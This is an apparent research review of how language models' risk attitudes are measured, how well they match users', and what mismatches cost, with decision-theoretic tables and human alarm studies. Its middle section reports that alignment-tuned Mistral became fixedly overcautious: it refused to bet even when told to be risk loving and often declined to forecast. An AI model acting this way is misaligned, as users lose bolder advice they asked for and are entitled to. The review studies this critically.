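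The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that shouldn't matter. With two identical portfolios, an even-handed chooser would pick each label equally often. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a split of roughly 58 to 42, while Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put practically all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster regard this as economically harmless, because both labels lead to the same portfolio. But their follow-up test on the seven open models shows that position also decided some choices between different portfolios. They presented each pair twice, with the portfolios swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same slot both times and so ended up with different portfolios. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of the pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of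 the pairs that the formula rated as equally good.

Adding a third portfolio also changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, even though the third was worse than both. On the researchers' index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose odds shifted by a factor of about 1.2, to 0.12 for Gemma 4, whose odds shifted by a factor of about 15. A 15-fold shift could turn a 3-to-1 preference for one portfolio into a 5-to-1 preference for the other.

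Buchanan and Foster then tried to train a model to have a chosen risk attitude. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to produce the score gaps of an almost risk-neutral chooser, with a β of 0.0001, and another to match a β of 0.0045. On portfolios that were not in the training data, the estimated β was 0.000087 for the first copy and 0.00456 for the second. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Based on their standard errors, both targets lie just outside, but the differences are too small to matter much to an investor.

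Training also made both copies treat identical portfolios almost equally. But in the more risk-averse copy, adding a worse third option changed the odds between the other two more than it had before training. The test portfolios had the same format as the training portfolios, so the experiment doesn't show whether either copy would apply its new risk attitude to decisions about insurance or patient care.

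### Six models and 100 people

Buchanan and Foster told their models every return and standard deviation, whereas Sun and colleagues designed tasks that required working out the danger from incomplete evidence. Sun and colleagues ran each task 100 times on each of six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2) and gave the same tasks to 100 people.

In the first task, the model steered a drone across a grid while a hidden wind pushed it sideways. A cautious model spent more moves correcting for the wind and fewer heading towards the goal. In the second, the model watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the third, it looked at the price histories of three assets and divided money among them. With each choice, the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100. For each model and task, the researchers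 fitted a curve that predicts the action, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), at every danger rating. They used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude.

Most models behaved consistently within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, it took the same kind of action at least 99% of the time. Grok 4 was the least consistent. In triage, it made its most common decision at a given level of danger in only 66% of cases.

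Five of the six models also kept the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six in the drone task but the most cautious in triage and investment. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33, which could easily arise by chance. It rises to 1 when Grok 4 is excluded.

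Dropping a model after seeing the results can make weak evidence look strong, but the agreement among the other five is unlikely to be chance. If the three rankings were random, there would be at most a 1-in-2,400 chance that removing one of the six models would leave the other five in the same order in all three. We can't tell from five models how common exceptions like Grok 4 are. An operator who had tested all six only on investments would have picked Grok 4 as the most cautious, although it took the most risk as a drone pilot.

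The danger ratings are a weaker part of the design. A model that habitually rates danger 20 points higher than another will look bolder even if the two treat every patient identically. Poorly calibrated probabilities cause a similar problem. Also, in the drone task the models rated the danger after the flight, so their ratings may partly reflect how the flight went rather than what they expected when they chose their moves.

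Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people, who ran from very cautious to very bold. Part of that gap arises because there were fewer models than people. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random will on average span only about half the range of 100 people. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, so the estimates for individuals may be noisier than those for models, which would make the people's range look wider. The finding is plausible, but six models are too few to show how much narrower their range is.

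### Fifty models and the effect of alignment tuning

Sun and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model helpful, honest and harmless, pushes models towards an average attitude to risk. They couldn't check this because they tested only finished models. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng compared models before and after such tuning in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), as part of a study of 50 models that they accessed in January 2025.

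All 50 models first completed five tasks, 100 times each. In two of them, the models described their own attitude to risk. In another, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would bet everything. In the other two tasks, the models chose one of six gambles of increasing risk, and chose between a share fund and government bonds.

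The models differed widely. When asked to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, Baichuan2-7B-Chat averaged 0 and Zephyr-7B-Beta averaged 8.11. Many called themselves risk averse, but some consistently took the riskiest option. Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold left the models' risk ranking broadly similar, most clearly in the choice between shares and bonds. Models with better scores on a public safety ranking tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. In the two tasks that showed it best, safety rank accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk rank.

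In the tuning experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained each of five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B) on 178 pairs of good and bad answers, about 60 each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In one pair, a user asks how to build a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. The researchers measured a model's ethics by how often it gave the good answer to similar questions.

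Mistral changed most. Its ethics scores rose from about half to nearly 100%, and its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. When it had $100 to bet, its bet fell from $58.75 to nothing. Its allocation to shares fell from 5.84 to 3.49 on a scale of 0 to 10. GPT-4o, which already gave the good answer more than 90% of the time, barely changed in its ethics scores or its risk-taking.

Across the five models, a 10% rise in ethics was associated with a fall in risk appetite of 2% to 8% of the task's scale, depending on the task. In the betting task, 8% is about 80 cents of the $10. Ouyang and colleagues ran each tuned model 500 times, but repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence about tuning, so the estimate rests on five models. Mistral, which had the largest rise in ethics, strongly influences it.

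The training may also have changed more than ethics. Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that this small model lost some general ability. The shift towards caution also appeared in the versions trained only on helpfulness or only on honesty. Their training examples didn't contain the word "risk", so the models were not simply copying warnings about it. Comparing them with a copy trained on a similar number of ethically neutral examples would show how much of the shift comes from the ethics rather than the retraining itself.

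Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could undo the caution. They told three versions of Mistral to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse, and then offered the bet again.

| Instruction | Original Mistral | Tuned for harmlessness only | Tuned for all three qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Be risk neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
| Be risk averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

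The researchers conclude that alignment creates a lasting aversion to risk that users can't easily override. The last column fits that conclusion, but the middle one doesn't, because the version tuned for harmlessness followed the instructions more closely than the original. The fully tuned version bet $1.05 with no instruction and less when told to love risk. In the choice between shares and bonds, it put 3.92 into shares when told to love risk, 3.43 when told to be neutral and 3.61 when told to be risk averse. A model that had become worse at following instructions would give much the same answers as one with a fixed dislike of risk, and in either case a user could not have got a bolder adviser by asking for one.

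In a final experiment, the Mistral versions read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 and predicted whether each company would raise its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average prediction fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the fully tuned version. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as zero, so the average could also be near zero because the fully tuned version often gave no forecast.

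The evidence that alignment tuning can make a model more cautious is good for one small model from 2023 but weak for the heavily tuned models that most people use. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4o before the experiment began, and nobody outside the company can test the untuned version.

### Does a model "have" a risk attitude?

Ouyang and colleagues write that each model has a remarkably stable "risk persona", and Sun and colleagues describe risk attitude as a property of the model rather than the task. Both teams support this with repeated questions, larger stakes or new tasks, but they kept the wording of each task largely fixed. Buchanan and Foster varied it, giving the seven open models the same kinds of portfolio in a compact layout and in a version with more neutral verbs, such as "select" instead of "choose", and then estimated β again.

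| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Every estimate is still positive, so these models still appear risk averse about portfolios, but the degree of risk aversion often changes with the prompt's wording or layout. Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse model in the original wording, the least risk-averse in the compact layout and the most risk-averse in the neutral wording. The compact layout alone brought its estimate almost to the value that the researchers had trained into their near-risk-neutral copy. The estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B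 hardly changed.

Letting four open models reason before answering also changed the results. β fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. The effect of an option's position grew stronger in all four. An estimate from one-word answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a product that lets it reason first.

Wording also affects models' choices in other kinds of decision. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) covers 82 models that faced a vote in which their own interest conflicted with the group's. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time when the wording stressed the risk to the individual, but chose the same option 68.8% of the time when a logically equivalent version stressed cooperation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*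 (2026) reports a similar instability in how Qwen3 models weigh a smaller reward now against a larger one later.

Other results, however, suggest that the wording of the prompt has a limited effect. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models about flights, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model affected the answers more than the wording of the prompt did. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of four reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those of four conversational ones, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference between the two groups persisted when the researchers varied the opening words of the prompt. But changing "You will be provided with" to "Here are" alters a prompt much less than a new layout does.

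People's risk attitudes vary from one area of life to another, so requiring a model's to be perfectly constant would be too strict. A more useful test is whether the variation within a model is small compared with the differences between models. In the table above, Gemma 4 passes this test and Llama 3.1 8B fails it. For a model that fails, a figure for risk attitude describes the model combined with a particular prompt. The figure can still be useful to a company whose product always uses the same prompt, if the company measures the attitude with that prompt.

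### Attitudes copied from the text in front of the model

Even with a fixed prompt, a model's attitude to risk may change if the product also reads documents. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B adopt the attitudes of people they read about, focusing on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Its strength, λ, is the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain. A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4 is worth taking with a λ of 1.1, because the loss counts as $4.40, but not with a λ of 1.8, because the loss then counts as $7.20.

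In one experiment, the models read about a fictitious study of such coin tosses and then faced the same choices themselves. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when the people in the study were loss averse and about 0.93 when they were unusually keen to gamble. GPT-4o's λ moved in the same direction, but less. The results were almost the same whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43, although a small group is much weaker evidence of how people in general behave.

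The models also copied choices that revealed no preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who wanted more money would. Both models still tended to favour Tenits afterwards, about as strongly as when they read that people had given up money to get Tenits.

The researchers then showed the models the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion in people, which reported average λs of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's own λ was 1.79 after the first abstract, which describes loss aversion as a bias, compared with 1.04 after the last and 1.09 with no abstract. Showing the whole paper instead of the abstract had a smaller but still large effect. Qwen's λ varied only between 1.05 and 1.17.

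This last experiment is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. A model that followed this instruction would have had little to base its answer on except the behaviour described in the abstract. The experiment with the fictitious study had no such instruction, so it is better evidence. When the researchers had GPT-4o consider all six coin tosses together, the copying mostly disappeared, and the two groups of answers differed only where the possible gain and loss were equal.

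Yechiam and Tarabeih present copying as an origin of the biases that models pick up in training, but they changed only the prompts, so their experiments can't show what training does. The results still matter for products that search for documents before they answer. An investment assistant that retrieves an article about nervous investors might recommend a safer portfolio than it otherwise would, even if the article called their nervousness a mistake.

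### Models from late 2026

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 both date from 2024, and newer models may be steadier. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most recent models in any of these experiments. It varies a sure payment from 5 to 15 units of an experimental currency to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure sum it values as much as a gamble. The researchers then changed the order of the options, the form of the answer and how they presented the choice. They also tried 37 variations in structure and 31 in meaning, and recorded how far the estimate moved.

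In a separate comparison across model generations, larger model families gave more stable answers. The portfolio results fit this pattern only partly, because answers hardly changed for either the large Gemma 4 or the small Qwen3 8B. If the pattern holds, the large swings in Llama 3.1 8B's answers may be a poor guide to the systems that now give most of the advice.

The risk attitudes of the newest models are also harder to measure. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* doesn't compare answers with and without reasoning for these four models, because users can't switch reasoning off in several of them. Researchers can't infer such a model's attitude from the scores for its first word, as Buchanan and Foster did with open models, so they have to estimate it from repeated choices the model makes after reasoning.

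## How much does a mismatch cost, in theory?

How much a mismatch harms the user depends on how many decisions it changes and how much worse each changed decision is for her. Some mismatches do almost no harm, while others leave her worse off than she would be without the system. Simple arithmetic can distinguish these cases, both for a yes-or-no decision and for a sum of money to invest.

### A yes-or-no decision

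Suppose a system recommends acting when the probability of an event exceeds t_A, and its user would act when it exceeds t_U. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) scale the costs of a false alarm and a miss so that they add up to 1. The user's best threshold then equals her cost of a false alarm. If she considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the costs are 0.9 and 0.1, so t_U is 0.1.

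In a case with probability p, acting costs her (1 − p) × t_U on average and holding back costs p × (1 − t_U). The difference is

(1 − p) × t_U − p × (1 − t_U) = t_U − p.

Each time the system makes a choice she would not have made, she loses an extra |p − t_U|. If her threshold is 0.1 and the system's is 0.5, she loses an extra 0.01 on a case at 0.11 and an extra 0.39 on a case at 0.49. She loses nothing extra on cases below 0.1 or above 0.5.

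If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average loss is

(t_A − t_U)² / 2.

Doubling the gap between the thresholds quadruples the loss, because it doubles both the number of disputed cases and the average loss in each. For the user with a threshold of 0.1, the figures are:

| System's threshold | Average loss from the mismatch | Average total cost | Cases the system gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
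| 0.10 | 0 | 0.045 | 59% |
| 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 66% |
| 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 75% |

Even with a perfectly matched system, the user has an average loss of 0.045, because outcomes are uncertain. A threshold of 0.5 nearly triples that loss. If she ignored the system and acted every time, she would raise a false alarm in half of all cases, and her average loss would be 0.05. She is therefore better off with no system than obeying one with a threshold above 0.20.

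Ranking these systems by accuracy reverses the order. A developer who chose the system that gets the largest share of cases right would pick the threshold of 0.5, which is the worst in the table for this user. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences.

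Whether an overcautious or a bold system is worse for the user can depend on how the probabilities are distributed. If they are spread evenly, this user loses only 0.004 with an overcautious system that acts above 0.01, far less than with a bold one that acts above 0.5. But real probabilities are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose she screens patients, and 80% of them have probabilities between 0 and 0.1, with the rest between 0.1 and 1. If the probabilities are spread evenly within each group, she loses 0.032 with the overcautious system and 0.018 with the bold one.

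A mismatch also does less harm when the system is better informed. If the system assigns a probability of 0.02 to half of the cases and 0.98 to the other half, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 lead to the same advice every time.

### A sum to invest

Thresholds can differ without changing a decision, but an investor can put any share of her savings into risky assets, so almost any difference in risk aversion changes the best choice a little. Suppose she divides her savings between a safe account and a share fund that returns 5 percentage points more on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. In the standard model, she values a portfolio at its average return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures her risk aversion. Her best share in the fund is

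w* = excess return / (γ × variance) = 0.05 / (γ × 0.04).

That is 25% for a γ of 5 and 62.5% for a γ of 2. Researchers can also infer investors' risk aversion from what they hold, as *Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios* (2020) does.

The table shows what an investor with a γ of 5 gets from advisers who assume other values. All figures are per year and relative to the safe account.

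| Adviser's γ | Share in the fund | Extra average return | Deduction for risk | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.25% | 0.63% | +0.63% |
| 4 | 31.25% | 1.56% | 0.98% | +0.59% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 2.50% | 2.50% | 0 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 3.13% | 3.91% | −0.78% |

The adviser with a γ of 4 costs her the equivalent of about £40 a year on savings of £100,000. The adviser with a γ of 2 costs her about £1,400 a year, which is the guaranteed payment that would compensate her for the extra risk. She would have been better off keeping everything in the safe account, but she would probably not notice, because her savings would on average grow faster than in the portfolio she should have had.

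The loss again grows with the square of the gap:

loss = (γ/2) × variance × (w − w*)².

Here γ is the investor's own risk aversion, so a cautious person loses more from the same error. An investor with a γ of 2 loses about 0.56% a year if her adviser puts her in the 25% portfolio, compared with 1.41% for the cautious investor in the 62.5% portfolio. In this model, an overcautious adviser who buys some of the fund always leaves the investor better off than she would be with the safe account alone. An adviser whose γ is less than half of hers always leaves her worse off than the safe account would.

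Because small gaps cost so little, a few options can serve many people fairly well. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) derives limits on how much people with different risk aversion can lose as a group when they have only a few options. Suppose investors' best shares in the fund range from 25% to 62.5%. If everyone gets the middle portfolio, the investor with a γ of 5 loses about 0.35% a year. If she can choose from three portfolios, with 31.25%, 43.75% and 56.25% in the fund, she loses about 0.04%.

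### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A user who knows a system's threshold can sometimes undo most of the harm. For example, the user who would act above 0.1 may get advice from a system that recommends acting only above 0.5. "Don't act" could then mean any probability up to 0.5. If all probabilities are equally common, the average probability in these cases is 0.25, which is above her threshold, so she should act anyway. That cuts her average loss from 0.125 to 0.05. But she now acts in every case, so the system's advice is no use to her. If the system gave her the probability instead, her average loss would be 0.045.

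In other cases, knowing the system's threshold doesn't help at all. Suppose the user would act above a probability of 0.5 and the system recommends acting above 0.1. The probability averages 0.55 in the cases where it recommends acting, so she should follow the advice even though she knows it is too cautious for her. Her average loss is 0.205, compared with 0.125 if she saw the probabilities, because the advice is the same for a case at 0.15 as for one at 0.95.

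Weather forecasters have long faced this problem. In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) assumed that forecasters who must give a whole community one yes-or-no forecast predict whichever outcome is more likely, which amounts to using a probability threshold of 0.5 for everyone.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measured the effect with real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winter of 2001–02. They predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Each user could pay a cost to prevent a larger loss, and did best by paying when the probability of rain exceeded the cost divided by the loss. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing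 from it, and would have done at least as well by always or never protecting themselves.

When Richardson gave users probabilities and let each choose a threshold, all of them did better than with a single yes-or-no forecast. Part of that gain came from better information, since the probabilities came from many runs of the weather model and the yes-or-no forecast from only one. But Richardson also turned the same probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts with a fixed threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each of these helped a narrower range of users. The cost-loss ratios he collected from earlier work were low: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A forecast of whichever outcome is more likely would therefore serve few of these users well. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* reports that its probability forecasts are worth more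 than its high-resolution single forecast at every ratio.

A probability is useful to everyone only if it is calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that when predictions are calibrated, a user can treat them as if they were the best possible. No other rule based on the same predictions would serve her better on average, however bad each kind of error is for her.

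Forecasters can build a threshold into the probabilities they publish. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology did this over most of the country's tropics in summer. Whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, forecasters raised the published chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which put a storm icon on the public forecast. If the true chance of a thunderstorm was 15%, an event organiser who cancels above 25% would have cancelled because of the Bureau's rule for showing icons.

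### When the user has information of her own

Users often have information that the system lacks, such as how a patient looks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study this with a simple model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A person and a system each get a different random number between 0 and 1, and the bad outcome happens when the two numbers add up to at least 1. Each number, taken alone, is therefore the probability of the bad outcome, so a person who gets 0.3 faces a 30% chance of it.

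Suppose the person again considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The model then gives these average costs:

| What the system tells her | What she does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Acts if her own number is above 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Yes or no, with a threshold of 0.1 | Combines it with her own number | 0.037 |
| Yes or no, with a threshold of 0.5 | Combines it with her own number | 0.023 |
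| Yes or no, with a threshold of 0.5 | Combines it, but thinks the threshold is 0.1 | 0.088 |
| Yes, no or "unsure", with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 | Combines it with her own number | 0.015 |
| Its number | Adds the two numbers | 0 |

She does better with a threshold of 0.5 than with one that matches her own. With a threshold of 0.1, a "yes" would be so common that she would learn little from it, whereas a threshold of 0.5 splits the system's cases in half. She then applies her own attitude to risk by holding back after a "no" unless her own number is above 0.55, and acting after a "yes" unless it is 0.05 or lower. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the best threshold for giving advice is generally not the best one for making the decision.

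But she has to know the system's threshold. If she assumes the system shares her caution, she treats each "no" as strong reassurance, and her cost is 0.088, almost twice what it would be with no advice. If she always follows the advice, her cost is 0.125. The same mismatch can therefore halve her cost or nearly triple it, depending on what she knows about the system and how she uses its advice.

The doctor may also have a personal reason to follow the system's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess add an extra penalty, such as an audit or a lawsuit, for mistakes made against a recommendation. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0.10 faces an extra penalty of 0.9 if she orders an unnecessary test after the system advised against it. Her threshold after such advice rises to 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so she acts as if she were much more willing to take risks. If the designer and the doctor agree on how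 bad each error is, this pressure can only make decisions worse. If they disagree, it may lead to decisions the designer prefers.

Even a calibrated probability can be hard to combine with information the system lacks. Suppose a system gives 100 patients a score of 0.30, and 30 of them are ill. It gives another 100 a score of 0.60, and 60 of them are ill. A doctor suspects illness in 30 of the lower-scoring patients, and 27 of those (90%) are ill. She also suspects it in 50 of the higher-scoring patients, and 30 of those (60%) are ill. If she treats only patients whose chance of being ill is above 75%, she should treat the lower-scoring patients she suspects are ill but not the higher-scoring ones. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that such situations can arise with perfectly calibrated scores, so acting more readily as the score rises is not always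 best.

### Handing over the decision

Long before AI agents, economists studied similar problems between managers and employees, and between investors and fund managers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises several of their results. Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that delegation saves the principal's attention but is risky when the agent has different aims and is costly to monitor. Aghion and Tirole pointed out in 1997 that whoever controls the information may have the real authority, even if someone else approves the decision. Dessein found in 2002 that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

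How closely a system's attitude to risk must match the user's depends on how much she needs its information. In the yes-or-no case, a user with a threshold of 0.1 and no information of her own can act every time with an expected loss of 0.05, so she should hand over the decision only to a system with a threshold below 0.20. A user with a threshold of 0.5 and no information of her own has an expected loss of 0.25 whether she always acts or never does, so she gains from handing over the decision to a system with any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

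In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to a principal who is unsure of an AI agent's beliefs and values. They prove that if she would delegate every possible decision to the agent, then once she learns its beliefs and values, she must agree with its preference between any two options. If they disagreed about one pair, the next decision might be between those two options. A system with a threshold of 0.11 therefore doesn't meet this standard for a user with a threshold of 0.10. But the theorem only addresses whether the user could ever lose by delegating, not how much, and in the evenly distributed case her average loss from that gap is only 0.00005.

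Delegating a limited set of decisions is much easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues describe an underconfident forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40% chance when dry weather is certain. Someone who knows nothing about the weather should let this forecaster decide whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, whatever the ticket costs. The forecaster will turn down some good bets, such as a 90p ticket on a day when rain is certain, but that person would have turned them down too.

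An AI agent may also have options that its principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Greater reach can make a mismatch much more costly. Suppose an adviser with a γ of 1 can borrow to invest. It would put 125% of the cautious investor's savings into the share fund, which would cost her the equivalent of 10% a year compared with her best choice. If she caps the fund at 30% of her savings, the same adviser would cost her about 0.025% a year.

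These calculations assume that someone knows the user's attitude to risk, but the user may find it hard to describe. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, predicted their choices in 13 new pairs. It was right 74% of the time when given their earlier choices, 71% when given their instructions and 65% when given neither.

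At a match rate of 74%, the other 26% of choices may have caused only small losses, because a person who values two lotteries almost equally loses almost nothing when the agent picks the wrong one. The agent that saw earlier choices matched 99% of the easy ones, where one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average, but only 69% of the hard ones, where the averages were closer. Ellis and Huang didn't measure the losses from mismatches.

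Participants said which version of the agent should choose for them, the one given their earlier choices or the one given their instructions. Among people for whom one version was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance.

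## What do people do with advice that carries a different risk attitude?

A user may notice that a system weighs errors differently than she does and adjust for it, ignore the system, or gradually come to decide as it does. Human-factors researchers have long studied a simpler case, the warning alarm, whose threshold also trades false alarms against misses. They use "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" to mean carrying on with other work while it is silent.

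Ideally, people would adapt to the kind of error their alarm system makes. If it never misses a fault but often gives false alarms, they should check each alarm before acting on it and ignore the equipment when there is no alarm. They should act at once on alarms from a system that never gives false ones but misses many faults, and keep watching the equipment the rest of the time.

### Alarms that sound too often or too rarely

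Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people do this. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. A fault occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The rest had an alarm that was right 60% of the time, and they knew which kind of error to expect from it.

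| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faults it signalled | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms in 40 trials without a fault | 32 | 0 |
| Alarms that were right | 56% | 100% |
| Silent trials that were right | 100% | 56% |
| Students' average response time to a fault | 1.91 seconds | 0.88 seconds |
| Response time when the alarm correctly sounded | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

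Students whose alarm was prone to misses adapted well. They responded to it about as fast as students with a perfect alarm, and they failed to report only 5% of the faults it missed. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms responded slowly even when it was right, probably because they checked the gauge first, yet they went along with 35% of the false alarms. They were slower and less accurate than students who had no alarm.

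They also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm did, even while their own alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. But this alarm eventually sounded in nine trials out of ten, so looking at the gauge in advance may have been sensible. The researchers doubted this explanation because looking ahead should have made the students faster. In later experiments, false alarms also weakened both responses. Misses weakened only reliance in some experiments, but slightly weakened compliance too in others.

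None of this shows how people respond to a mismatch in risk attitude. Dixon and colleagues paid bonuses for good performance but don't report the payoffs for a miss or a false alarm, so it is unclear which alarm better suited the students' goals. A laboratory task can reveal a mismatch only if its payoffs are fully specified. Otherwise, we can't tell whether someone who departs from the advice is making a mistake or sensibly correcting for advice that weighs the errors differently than they do.

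### Which errors people will accept

People sometimes mind misses more than false alarms. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Each participant used one of two versions to deal with 20 emails. Both versions were right about 10 emails, but one made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other two false alarms and eight misses.

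The 325 participants in the final analysis preferred the version with more false alarms, although the researchers, like many practitioners, had expected the opposite. Participants rated that version's accuracy about 13 percentage points higher, and their average acceptance of it was 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the version with fewer false alarms.

People may have rated the version with more false alarms as more accurate because they took the scale's wording literally. The scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meetings". On a literal reading, the higher rating was correct, because that version found 71% of the meeting requests and the other found 38%.

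Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people accepted false alarms because they could recover from them easily. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but after a miss she has to enter the meeting's date and time herself. If a miss is five times as much trouble as a false alarm, the preferred version's errors cause 8 + 2 × 5 = 18 units of trouble and the other version's cause 2 + 8 × 5 = 42. But with the hard-to-read gauge, checking a false alarm took real effort. These two experiments suggest that people's tolerance for an error depends on how much work it makes for them, though neither measured that work.

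The researchers also offered some participants a slider for the assistant's threshold. In a preliminary study, 87% of those who saw it moved it, and people who saw it felt more in control. The researchers could not tell whether participants had chosen well, because the preliminary study ended before they used the assistant with the new setting, and in the main study the assistant made a fixed set of errors.

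### Users who set the threshold themselves

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) tested whether people can choose a good threshold when the payoffs are fully specified. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students acted as quality inspectors. A detector showed red for a product that seemed faulty and green for one that seemed intact, and the student then decided whether to produce it. The students knew what share of products was faulty, either 15% or 85%, and how many points they would lose for each error. They set the detector's threshold themselves and could change it after every 10 products. They earned up to about $7, depending on their scores.

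The best threshold depends on a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more likely a reading is to come from a faulty product than from an intact one. If correct decisions earn nothing and a share p of products is faulty, the detector should show red for readings with a ratio above

β* = (1 − p)/p × C_FP/C_FN.

In some batches a miss lost 120 points and a false alarm lost 50, and in others the penalties were reversed. When 15% of products are faulty, β* is about 2.4 if misses carry the larger penalty and 13.6 if false alarms do. Switching the larger penalty from misses to false alarms should therefore multiply the threshold by almost 6, whatever the share of faulty products. On average, the students multiplied it by only about 1.6, and practice didn't bring them closer to the optimal change.

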